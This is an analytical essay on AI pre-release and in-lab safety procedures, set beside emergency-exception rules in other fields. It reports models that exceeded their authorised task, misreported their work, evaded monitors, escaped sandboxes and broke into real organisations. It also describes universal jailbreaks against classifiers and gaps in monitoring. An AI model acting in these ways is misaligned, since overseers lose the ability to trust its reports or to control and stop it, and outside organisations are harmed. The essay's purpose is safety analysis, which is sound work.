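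thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three former OpenAI safety researchers made a similar complaint. OpenAI describes these projects as a first phase, and plans to tell Transluce in early 2027 how test results affect its release decisions. Outsiders will need that information to judge whether the tests prevent anything.

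Embedded evaluators can do slow work without delaying a launch, because they work alongside development instead of waiting for a finished model. But Apollo's four months will not end until March, and OpenAI may have released another model by then. A developer that wants such findings to affect a particular release has to agree in advance which ones must be ready before it.

### Sign-off and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

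Executive sign-off can stop a launch that the tests have shown to be unsafe. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders then decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The leaders had a more detailed report on Astra's safeguards than the public did. They need time to read such a report and question the people who wrote it, but any time that passes before they start only delays the release.

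Managers launched the GPT-4o update even though they knew testers had doubts about it. Their decision shows that sign-off does little to protect people when nobody has decided what should count against a launch.

Similar evidence led to the opposite decision in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, as part of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. On September 28 it said it had shelved the release because the model failed to meet its standards in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. Mint also reports that the model sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe.

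Delaying the model held back a useful improvement. According to Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to give up on difficult tasks. A model that keeps going is more useful, but it may also keep going when it should stop and ask for permission. Jain said the company had to weigh that benefit against the risk, and the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work honestly.

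The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The case is the clearest example among OpenAI's releases of a test that changed a decision. It also suggests that the company kept its May 2025 promise to let problems such as deception block a launch.

The case has weaknesses as evidence. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the reports do not name them, so outsiders cannot judge how bad the results were. Nor can anyone know how much harm the release would have caused. The timing may also have influenced the decision, because another failure would have been unusually embarrassing. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test in July, and OpenAI had just paused some of its training after a further incident.

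### System cards

A system card usually comes out with the model, so readers cannot use it to stop the launch, but it gives outsiders information they can use to question the developer's reasoning. OpenAI's card for Astra, for example, reports that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update without such a document. The company writes system cards for big launches, but it had expected this update to be subtle. It did not announce the update in advance, and later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. If someone had been required to list the update's known weaknesses before the launch, the testers' unease would have been an obvious entry.

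A card also has to be correct. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had changed several test results in its launch announcement within about a day of publishing it. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of failures in its alignment tests does not prove that the model is reliable elsewhere, so readers who decided to trust the model in the first week did so without that warning. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the tests wrongly. The wrong scores had been public for 19 days.

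It is better for a company to publish corrections than to stay silent, and one that feared criticism for each correction might publish less. But most of the work on a card can happen while the tests are still running, so making it accurate need not cause much delay. It is worth waiting for someone who did not produce the main figures to check them before executives use them to approve the release.

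### How the procedures compare

These ratings are based on what each procedure has been shown to do in actual releases, so a low rating may only mean that nobody has measured the benefit.

| Procedure | Protection shown | Delay caused | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Substantial for cyberattacks, where they led to restricted access; slight for biology once a model already has the High protections | Hours or days for most tests; laboratory studies take longer but need not hold up a release | Moderate: they changed decisions, but nobody has measured the harm prevented |
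| Hands-on testing by staff | Gave the only warning about the GPT-4o update | Probably days | Weak: one case, and no record of false alarms |
| Red-teaming | Finds weaknesses that engineers then repair | Short for automated attacks, longer for repairs and retests | Moderate: many recorded attacks, though the developer chose most of them |
| Outside testing | Revealed a risk in Astra that OpenAI's own results did not suggest | Depends on the time allowed; embedded work can run alongside development | Weak to moderate: useful findings, but no known case of a cancelled release |
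| Executive sign-off | Mixed: held back GPT-6.1 Astra but let the GPT-4o update through | Short if executives read the results promptly | Weak: two decisions at one company |
| System cards | None shown before release; some help to users and critics afterwards | Little if staff write them during testing | Weak: no measured effect on harm |

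## Safeguards and change control after release and inside the laboratory

Some safeguards operate whenever a model is running, including during training and testing. They mostly take up computing power and staff time rather than delaying releases, so people who complain about delay seldom mean them. Several failed inside AI laboratories in 2026.

### What safeguard classifiers stop and what they cost

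Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifiers that the company added to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Staff sorted possible uses of the model into three groups: forbidden, clearly harmless, and possibly legitimate but also potentially helpful to someone making a weapon. They generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers screened users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of content, which at first covered only biological weapons.

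Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse mainly target the *universal jailbreak*, a technique that reliably gets past them on one question after another. Making a weapon takes many steps over a long time, so Anthropic worries less about a jailbreak that yields a single fact.

The company had published a test of the method in January 2025, using 10,000 computer-generated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations, a difference small enough to be chance, and increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7 per cent.

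If each attempt has a 4.4 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who tries fifteen times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. But an attacker who needs twenty separate answers would have to make about 450 attempts, and a company that watches for misuse should notice the account long before then. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because the attacker can use the same trick for all twenty answers.

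Such jailbreaks are hard to find but exist. In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to get eight forbidden answers from a model protected by the classifiers. Four of the 339 participants got all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a successor that needs less computation. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the detector adds 0.5 per cent to the computation and flags 2 per cent of exchanges, and the larger classifier would add 25 per cent if it checked everything, the total increase is 0.5 + 0.02 × 25 = 1 per cent. Anthropic reports about the same increase for the real system. It also reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on ordinary traffic. For a service with ten million conversations a day,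 that would mean about 5,000 refusals a day instead of 38,000.

Anthropic's testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The next month, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated method that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The method sets off the classifiers many times before it succeeds, so the researchers recommended looking for patterns across many conversations as well as judging each one alone.

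Anthropic already does some of this. It says it runs slower monitors on conversations afterwards, and that these perform better than the classifiers because no user is waiting for them. The monitors also show how often the classifiers fail. When staff find a new jailbreak, they generate many variations of it and train the classifiers on those, aiming to fix the weakness within days or weeks.

A classifier that is ready in time does not delay a release and can bring it forward. With the classifiers running, Anthropic could release Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed them. More than nine months later, Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. If Anthropic had waited for a clear answer, it would have delayed Opus 4 by those months.

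The figures for computing cost don't include the work of the several departments that had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, deal with customers' complaints about false alarms, and decide which vetted users should get exemptions. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's products would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without something like the company's safety policy, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

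### Reviewing changes to a live system

After release, engineers keep changing a model's instructions and the software and machines that run it, so earlier test results may no longer apply. *Change control* means someone other than the author approves each change before it reaches users, and the company keeps a record so it can undo the change.

On May 14, 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. xAI said the change had violated its policies and bypassed its usual review. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and staff a team around the clock to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed.

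A second employee could have read the new instruction in a minute. xAI already required such a review, but its systems let somebody skip it. A company can prevent this by making the software reject any change that a second person hasn't approved. It also needs someone on call to approve changes at night. When OpenAI discovered that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, it changed the model's instructions on a Sunday evening, and a slow review would have prolonged the harm.

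Review has limits too. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks after another update, which was live for about 16 hours. xAI blamed a change to the code that feeds the chatbot, and this time did not claim that anyone had bypassed a review.

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems Anthropic uses to run Claude made some of its answers worse. From August 5, the first sent 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change on August 29 made this more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a bug in the software that translates Anthropic's code for its chips, sometimes made Claude skip the most likely next word.

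None of these faults changed Claude's weights, so even a perfect evaluation of the weights would have missed them. Anthropic had also rolled out its changes in stages, starting with small groups of users. In an account published that September, Anthropic said its evaluations had missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults overlapped and produced confusing symptoms. Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

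Even continuous tests may not find a small fault quickly. Suppose a model normally gives a bad answer 5 per cent of the time, and a routing fault sends 0.8 per cent of requests to the wrong server, where half of them get bad answers. The overall rate of bad answers rises to about 5.4 per cent. A company would have to grade about 48,000 answers from before the fault began and another 48,000 from after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Counting the requests that reach the wrong type of server would be much easier, since the correct number is zero. An engineer could probably write that check in an afternoon, and it wouldn't delay any release.

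### Protecting the weights from theft

Classifiers do nothing against a thief who runs stolen weights on his own computers. Anthropic's 2025 report lists more than 100 new security measures, two of which are especially relevant to protecting the weights.

One safeguard is a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. The weights of a large model fill an enormous file, while the answers that users receive are short pieces of text, so a company can set this limit without cutting off its customers. The limit makes theft slow, which gives security staff time to notice it.

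Suppose the file is one terabyte and a thief can copy one gigabyte an hour without setting off an alarm. Copying the whole file takes about 42 days. If the company usually finds intruders within ten days, the thief gets less than a quarter of it. At ten gigabytes an hour, he has the whole file in just over four days. The limit works only if copying takes longer than detection, so a company can strengthen it by lowering the permitted rate or finding intruders faster.

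Anthropic called its first version preliminary and expected to reach a low enough limit only "over time". The work had already helped staff detect intrusions, because they had to find out where data was leaving the company's systems. Anthropic has not published figures on how much harder the limit makes a theft.

The other measure is two-person authorisation. An employee who needs access to the weights must verify their identity with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval. A criminal who takes over one employee's account cannot reach the weights with that account alone. The access also expires automatically. Each request probably takes a few minutes. The measure adds little if the second person approves everything without reading it, and a company could check for this by occasionally submitting a request with an absurd reason.

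Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to the code around the weights. It uses Claude to help review routine changes so that engineers aren't held up, and it says the measures have not significantly slowed them down. But if Claude also wrote the change, it may miss the same errors in review that it missed while writing.

All these measures are meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. Anthropic did not claim that they would stop the most capable state attackers or a sophisticated insider with access to the weights.

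Karnofsky considers the limit on outgoing data a fairly good bet, though he says this is debatable. He also thinks Anthropic would probably have met its security standard without it. The limit may still become necessary against stronger attackers. His larger worry is that the company's policy emphasized model weights so heavily that the company may have neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small repairs that protect against all kinds of attack. In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks, so time they spent on one measure was not available for another.

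This is one insider's judgement, and he does not measure what the company lost. But he had pushed for the emphasis on weights himself, so he has little reason to exaggerate its drawbacks.

### Models under test that reached real organisations

Much of the trouble in 2026 came from failures of ordinary security. Developers test whether a model can break into computers by letting it attack practice targets in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. If the isolation fails, the model may attack a real organisation.

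KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The next table gives the main ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Incident in 2026 | Protection that was missing |
|---|---|
| July: OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face | Isolation strong enough for models with advanced hacking skills, and monitoring of this kind of work |
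| July: an OpenAI model broke into a real website during a partner's test | A check that the sandbox had no internet connection |
| Disclosed in July: Claude models under test broke into three organisations | A check that the sandboxes were set up correctly, and a prompt review of the test records |
| September: an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the internet | Correct network settings, and an automatic stop that worked |

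The partner in the second case was Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers. OpenAI explains that the practice environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and that the target's invented name happened to be a real web address. A short check would have prevented the harm, either by trying to reach an outside site from the sandbox or by looking up whether anyone owned the name.

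Meta reported a similar incident in August and also blamed a faulty setup in tests run by Irregular. Developers that hire the same contractor can suffer a common-cause failure even if they share nothing else. Developers should therefore check a contractor's sandbox themselves.

Anthropic found its three cases when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. If each organisation appeared in only one run, someone reading 1,000 random runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding any of the three. Checking the connection before each batch of tests takes far less work than reading the records afterwards, and it prevents the harm.

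### Monitoring and the ability to stop a model

Isolation can fail in ways nobody has thought to check, so developers also monitor what models do in the sandbox. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored its largest training runs and its own staff's use of its most capable models, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, calls close attention to agents' records the "101 of agent monitoring".

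OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the expanded system. Small detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a *token* (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of events. If a serious security breach seems likely, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

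OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it watches, though the figure varies greatly between tasks. Anthropic reports 1 per cent for its newer classifiers, but these look for one narrow kind of content, while OpenAI's monitors have to follow long tasks and identify the purpose of a model's actions. This kind of monitoring takes up computers that could otherwise be used for research, but it does not add a waiting period.

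Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the records of the July incident through it. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models had left their sandbox, which would have given staff more than 30 hours to step in before the models broke into Hugging Face.

The replay probably overstates how well the system works, because OpenAI designed the system after studying this incident. The recorded models also could not react to being monitored, whereas Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when told to.

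The September incident was a fairer test because nobody knew beforehand what would happen. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member began looking at it three minutes later. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the training run failed to stop automatically as OpenAI had planned, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. That is about five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August for ruling out a false alarm in the most serious cases.

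OpenAI's monitoring therefore detected the problem well but was poor at ending it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company has since built a central control that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams do not each have to build their own. Somebody still has to give the order. A company can test this with unannounced drills, in which it plants a false breach and times how long staff take to stop the run.

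Outside reviewers have also found gaps in the monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a trial review earlier that year by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research. They found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. METR may learn more from its new assessment, which covers the monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run.

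OpenAI's problems may be wider than the published incidents suggest. California sued the company in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general alleges in the lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

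### What OpenAI did during its pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. After the July incident, it stopped research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access. It let jobs resume one by one as staff judged them safe or moved them to more secure systems.

For two weeks, OpenAI also paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run longer, until August 28. In the meantime, engineers strengthened the sandboxes, expanded the monitoring, and added network barriers so that one failure would not open a route to the internet. OpenAI says that meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but has not given a figure for the cost.

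The second pause followed the September incident and covered training and internal use of the most capable models. It lasted 11 days and ended on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI then repaired. The company found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors.

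Both pauses were useful because OpenAI spent them gathering evidence and preparing defences. But waiting until a pause to find a faulty setting delays training. OpenAI could have had the agents attack copies of the research systems months earlier, while training continued, and it now runs such attacks continuously.

Some restrictions have outlasted the pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company trains its frontier models without live internet access and that its new safety requirements slow releases. The replacement, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world", contains stored web pages, so models can still learn to search and browse. Diario TI notes that OpenAI will keep this rule until its safeguards improve enough to justify wider access, without specifying what would count as enough. Unless OpenAI decides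 on a test, the rule may last long after it is needed, or be dropped to meet a deadline.

Protecting weights does not usually delay a model, but Anthropic did delay pre-training its next model, partly to make the weights harder to steal.

### A two-hour check and a two-week review

The cost of a procedure is a poor guide to how much harm it prevents. Suppose the invented company sets up 200 sandboxes a year. One in 50 has an internet connection by mistake, and one in ten of those mistakes leads to a break-in at another organisation. The company can expect

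200 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.4 break-ins a year.

An engineer spends two hours checking each sandbox from the inside and finds nine out of ten of the mistaken connections. These checks take 400 hours a year and prevent 0.36 break-ins. Ten people spend two weeks, or 800 hours in total, reviewing a new model's hacking skills. Their review prevents no break-ins, because it can show only whether the model can break into computers. If the reviewers find that it can, the company has even more reason to check its sandboxes.

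The comparison applies only to this hazard. Developers can't use a network check to find out whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen. Without the review, the company might not know that it needed a secure sandbox.

Engineers have thousands of settings to check and cannot spend two hours on each, so a missed check also looks easier in hindsight than it was. This is partly why OpenAI's repairs were so expensive. The best answer is to try to reach the outside world from the sandbox instead of checking each setting, since a successful connection reveals a fault whatever caused it. A simple test might still have missed September's fault, which gave only limited access, so OpenAI also needed monitoring.

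A review can also ensure that someone runs the quick checks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a document could require a connection test result from the same day before the run continues. A statement that the sandbox was isolated would not, alone, protect against the mistake in Irregular's tests, where the models' instructions also stated that they had no internet access.

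## When an emergency justifies suspending a procedure

If a company requires a fresh connection test before every training run, someone will eventually want to skip it because a run is urgent. If the company never allows exceptions, staff may follow a rule that makes an accident worse. If it allows one whenever somebody claims urgency, people will skip the procedure when they are rushed and most likely to make mistakes. Lawmakers have faced this problem in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and, more recently, AI.

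### Four ways to save time

In an *emergency deviation*, the person handling an emergency departs from a safety procedure because there is no time to ask anyone. Suppose a company requires ten people to spend two weeks attacking a new safeguard classifier before release. If criminals find a way around the current classifier at three in the morning, the engineer on duty might switch on a replacement that has had one day of testing, and tell her managers immediately afterwards.

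Someone with the authority to grant a waiver must do so before anybody departs from the rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* distinguishes waivers from emergency departures. A nuclear plant that must act immediately to protect the public can depart from its licence without the regulator's approval. A plant that has temporarily breached a licence condition, and would have to shut down with no benefit to safety, can ask the regulator not to enforce the condition for the time being.

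The company could also run a faster version of the same check by having twenty people attack the classifier for one week. If they find as much as ten people would in two weeks, the company gives up no protection and doesn't need an emergency to justify the change. Vaccine makers likewise gave up no protection when they overlapped their trials in 2020.

Skipping the test attacks without permission to meet a Thursday launch date is a violation, even if it does no harm. A launch deadline is not an emergency, even if the team calls it one afterwards. Permission does not make skipping a procedure safe either, as NASA's repeated waivers before the Challenger disaster showed.

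### Five exceptions in law

American pilots have the widest freedom to suspend a procedure. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a pilot depart from any of the general flight rules in an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action, but only as far as the emergency requires. She does not have to ask first, and she has to send a written report only if the regulator requests one. Other aircraft may be relying on her air traffic control clearance, so if she departs from it, she must tell the controllers as soon as possible and get a new one, according to *Pilot Responsibility and Authority* (2015), from the FAA's manual for pilots.

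The nuclear exception exists partly because plant owners had been reluctant to take some emergency actions, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes to Permit Utilities to Take Certain Emergency Actions* (1982). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* contains a closely matching version for a newer class of licence. A plant may take reasonable action that its licence forbids if the public needs protection immediately and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. A senior operator must approve the action first, and the Commission's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) confirms that nobody of lower rank may do so.

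The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant an *emergency use authorisation* for a medical product it has not approved. The health secretary must first declare that an emergency justifies such authorisations. The FDA then needs only a reasonable belief that the product may be effective, whereas normal approval of a drug requires substantial evidence that the drug is effective.

The European Union's AI Act normally requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to complete a *conformity assessment*, a formal check against the law's requirements, before they sell them. An exception lets a national authority allow a system into use before the assessment is finished. *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the permitted grounds, including public security, the protection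 of life and health, and the protection of key infrastructure. According to DATUREX's *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, the authority must withdraw a permission that the European Commission finds unjustified. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* did not change this exception but postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

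The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as memorandum M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to take minimum precautions with AI that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. These include testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring. An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of them for a particular application.

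The table gives the terms of each exception, with those of M-25-21 as issued in April 2025.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | What they must show | Time limit | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's authority (14 CFR 91.3) | An in-flight emergency that needs immediate action | The pilot in command | Nothing beforehand | The emergency itself | A written report if the regulator asks |
| Departure from a nuclear licence (10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y)) | An emergency in which the public needs immediate protection | At least a licensed senior operator | No permitted action that protects as well is immediately apparent | The emergency itself | To the regulator within an hour |
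| Emergency use authorisation | The health secretary's declaration | The FDA | The product may be effective, its benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available | None fixed: it ends with the declaration or when the FDA revokes it | The FDA publishes its decision and can require reports of side effects |
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or danger to life | A national authority | The request is justified and the system meets the law's technical requirements | A limited period while the assessment continues | The authority informs the Commission and other member states |
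| M-25-21 waiver | A precaution would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The agency's chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | A written risk assessment of that system in its setting | None fixed: the officer must recertify the waiver every year | To the White House budget office within 30 days, plus a public summary |

### The conditions they share

None of the five rules spells out every condition, but together they suggest seven for suspending a procedure:

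1. Serious harm is close.
2. The procedure really is what stands in the way of preventing it.
3. No quicker step would give equivalent protection.
4. A named person or office makes the decision.
5. The departure goes no further than the emergency requires.
6. Somebody records it and tells the people who rely on the rule.
7. The normal procedure returns at a set time or after a set event.

People in a hurry are most likely to overlook the possibility of a quicker step. Let *h* be the expected harm from each day of delay, *T* the number of days the full check takes, and *H* the expected harm the check prevents. Skipping the check is better than waiting for it if

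*hT* > *H*.

Suppose each day of delay costs $5 million, the check takes 14 days, and it prevents $60 million of expected harm. Waiting then costs $70 million and skipping costs $60 million, so a manager who considers only these two options will skip. But if a two-day version of the check would prevent 80 per cent of the harm, using it costs

2 × $5 million + 0.2 × $60 million = $22 million.

The emergency makes the full check too slow, but it does not justify having no check at all.

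### Where the rules differ

The main difference is how much time the decision-maker has. A pilot may have seconds, so the law lets her act alone and explain later. The FDA has days or weeks, so it has to weigh evidence and publish its decision. An AI developer that wants to release a model early nearly always has days too, so it has little reason to act first and explain later, unless an engineer has to shut something down at night.

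Pilots also have a strong reason to depart from a rule only when they must, because they may die with their passengers if they are wrong. An executive who approves a risky release usually faces much less danger than the people the model might harm. This is a good reason to require more proof from the executive and to have someone outside the product team decide.

The rules also differ in what they suspend. Article 46 postpones only the formal assessment, because the authority must still conclude that the system meets the law's technical requirements. An emergency use authorisation goes further by lowering the standard of evidence. The pilot's exception can remove a rule altogether, but only for that flight.

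M-25-21 sets the loosest conditions for suspending a procedure. It allows a waiver if a precaution would make people less safe, for instance if testing meant switching off a flood warning system during a storm. It also allows one if the precaution would unacceptably impede critical operations, even when there is no danger. When the White House (2025) announced the memorandum, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, complained of "unnecessary bureaucracy". Each waiver still needs written reasons and a yearly review.

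It also matters who may declare the emergency. A separate passage of the Code of Federal Regulations lets nuclear plants depart from their licences for reasons of national security, but only to meet objectives that the country's highest military authority has designated through the regulator. A plant owner cannot claim this exception on its own judgment.

None of the five covers an AI company that wants to cut short its tests of a general-purpose model. Article 46 does not apply to the duty to evaluate such models, and M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, so developers have to write their own exceptions.

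### Coronavirus tests in February 2020

Four recent cases show what happens when only some of the conditions hold. In the first, a regulator waited too long to make an exception.

On February 4, 2020, the US government declared that the new coronavirus justified emergency authorisations for tests. The FDA authorised one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) the same day. The declaration also made it harder for other laboratories to use their own tests. The FDA normally chose not to enforce its rules on tests that hospitals and universities had developed themselves, but during the emergency it expected these laboratories to get an authorisation first.

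Within days, state laboratories checked the CDC's kits before using them on patients and found that many gave inconclusive results. This check clearly protected people, but the country then had no other authorised test. Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, emailed the FDA an application for his laboratory's test and learned that he also had to mail a copy on paper and on disc.

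On February 29, the FDA began allowing qualified laboratories to use their own tests as soon as they had validated them, provided they applied for authorisation within 15 business days.

By then all the conditions for an exception had held for weeks. The virus was spreading, the approval rule was keeping working tests out of use, and each laboratory could validate its own test quickly. The FDA took 25 days to reach an arrangement it could have announced with the declaration. The delay probably let infections spread unnoticed, but nobody can say how many, because faulty kits and supply shortages also held up testing.

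The FDA was right to postpone its review rather than abolish it. Two of its officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later reported that 82 of 125 laboratory applications had problems with the test's design or validation. They had an interest in defending the agency's role, and some of the problems may have been small. Still, if even a quarter of those 82 tests would have misled doctors, the review caught about 20 bad tests.

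### Antibody tests in March 2020

The FDA soon made the opposite mistake with antibody tests, which look for signs in the blood of a past infection. On March 16, the agency let companies sell these tests without its authorisation if they validated the tests themselves, notified the agency and labelled the tests as unreviewed. Well over a hundred came onto the market, some of them inaccurate and some sold with false claims of FDA approval.

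On May 4, the FDA required companies to apply for authorisation within 10 business days. It also required tests to detect at least 90 per cent of people who had been infected and to give a negative result to at least 95 per cent of those who had not.

The standards mattered because few people had been infected yet. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have had the virus. A test that just meets the standards gives 45 of them a correct positive result but also gives a false positive to about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of the positive results are wrong. If the test gives a correct negative result to only 85 per cent of uninfected people, the false positives rise to about 143, and roughly three in four positive results are wrong. People who believed a false positive might have thought they were immune and stopped taking precautions.

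The FDA made much the same exception for antibody tests as it had for the laboratories, but the case for it was weaker. Hospitals use tests for current infection to decide whom to isolate that day, while antibody tests mostly help researchers estimate how far a virus has spread. Those researchers could have waited a few weeks or used a small number of reviewed tests. The exception was also broader, since it covered commercial manufacturers and set no deadline for them to apply. In 2021, Shuren and Stenzel acknowledged that the March policy had been flawed.

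### Hydroxychloroquine

On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. The evidence was mainly laboratory experiments and reports on small numbers of patients. The authorisation covered only drugs from the national stockpile, and only patients for whom a clinical trial was not available or feasible.

Most of the conditions appeared to hold. Patients were dying, no approved treatment existed, and a named agency, the FDA, had made a narrow, public exception. The FDA revoked the exception on June 15 because the drug was unlikely to work and could cause dangerous heart rhythms.

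A large randomized trial was a quicker way to get good evidence, and it was an option from the start. The British trial RECOVERY began randomly assigning patients to hydroxychloroquine on March 25 and stopped on June 5. It enrolled patients for 72 days, a week less than the 79 days that the American emergency authorization for the drug lasted. Of the 1,561 patients who got the drug, 27 per cent died within 28 days, compared with 25 per cent of the 3,155 who got only the usual care. Chance could explain the difference, but the result ruled out any large benefit.

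About a third of the patients in this comparison received the drug, so doctors in the trial did not have to withhold it from everyone to get this evidence. American officials could have spent the same weeks getting far more of the stockpile to patients in trials. However, they could not know in March that a trial would finish so fast, and a small hospital may have had no trial to offer.

The FDA deserves credit for ending the exception. A procedure for revoking it existed from the start, and the agency used it less than two weeks after the trial's result. A company that grants itself an exception should likewise write down what evidence would end it.

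### Cloudflare's outage of December 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for millions of websites. In early December 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Attackers began exploiting it within hours, so Cloudflare had a real emergency.

To protect its customers better, the company began gradually releasing a change that let its filters examine more data in each request. Engineers then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so on December 5 the engineers switched it off through a separate system that sends new settings to the whole network within seconds.

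Switching it off exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed in older software for years. Servers returned errors for about 28 per cent of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. Automatic alerts went off within about three minutes, and the company restored service after about 25 minutes.

The security fix was urgent, but it was still going through a staged rollout. The change that caused the outage only turned off a tool, and nothing suggests that customers would have been less safe if a staged rollout had delayed that change by an hour.

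If the engineers had sent the new setting to 1 per cent of the network for ten minutes, the alerts would probably have stopped it there, and the errors would have affected about 0.3 per cent of traffic. Cloudflare already knew the danger, because it had caused a longer outage on November 18 by sending another file to its whole network at once. It was still working on gradual releases for such files when the second outage happened.

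A company that defends others against attacks needs a way to change everything at once. But because a fast emergency channel is convenient, staff will also use it for changes that could wait, as the engineers who switched off the testing tool probably did. The company could make the channel slightly inconvenient, for example by requiring the user to type a reason and name the harm that an hour's delay would cause.

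### A capable model for defenders

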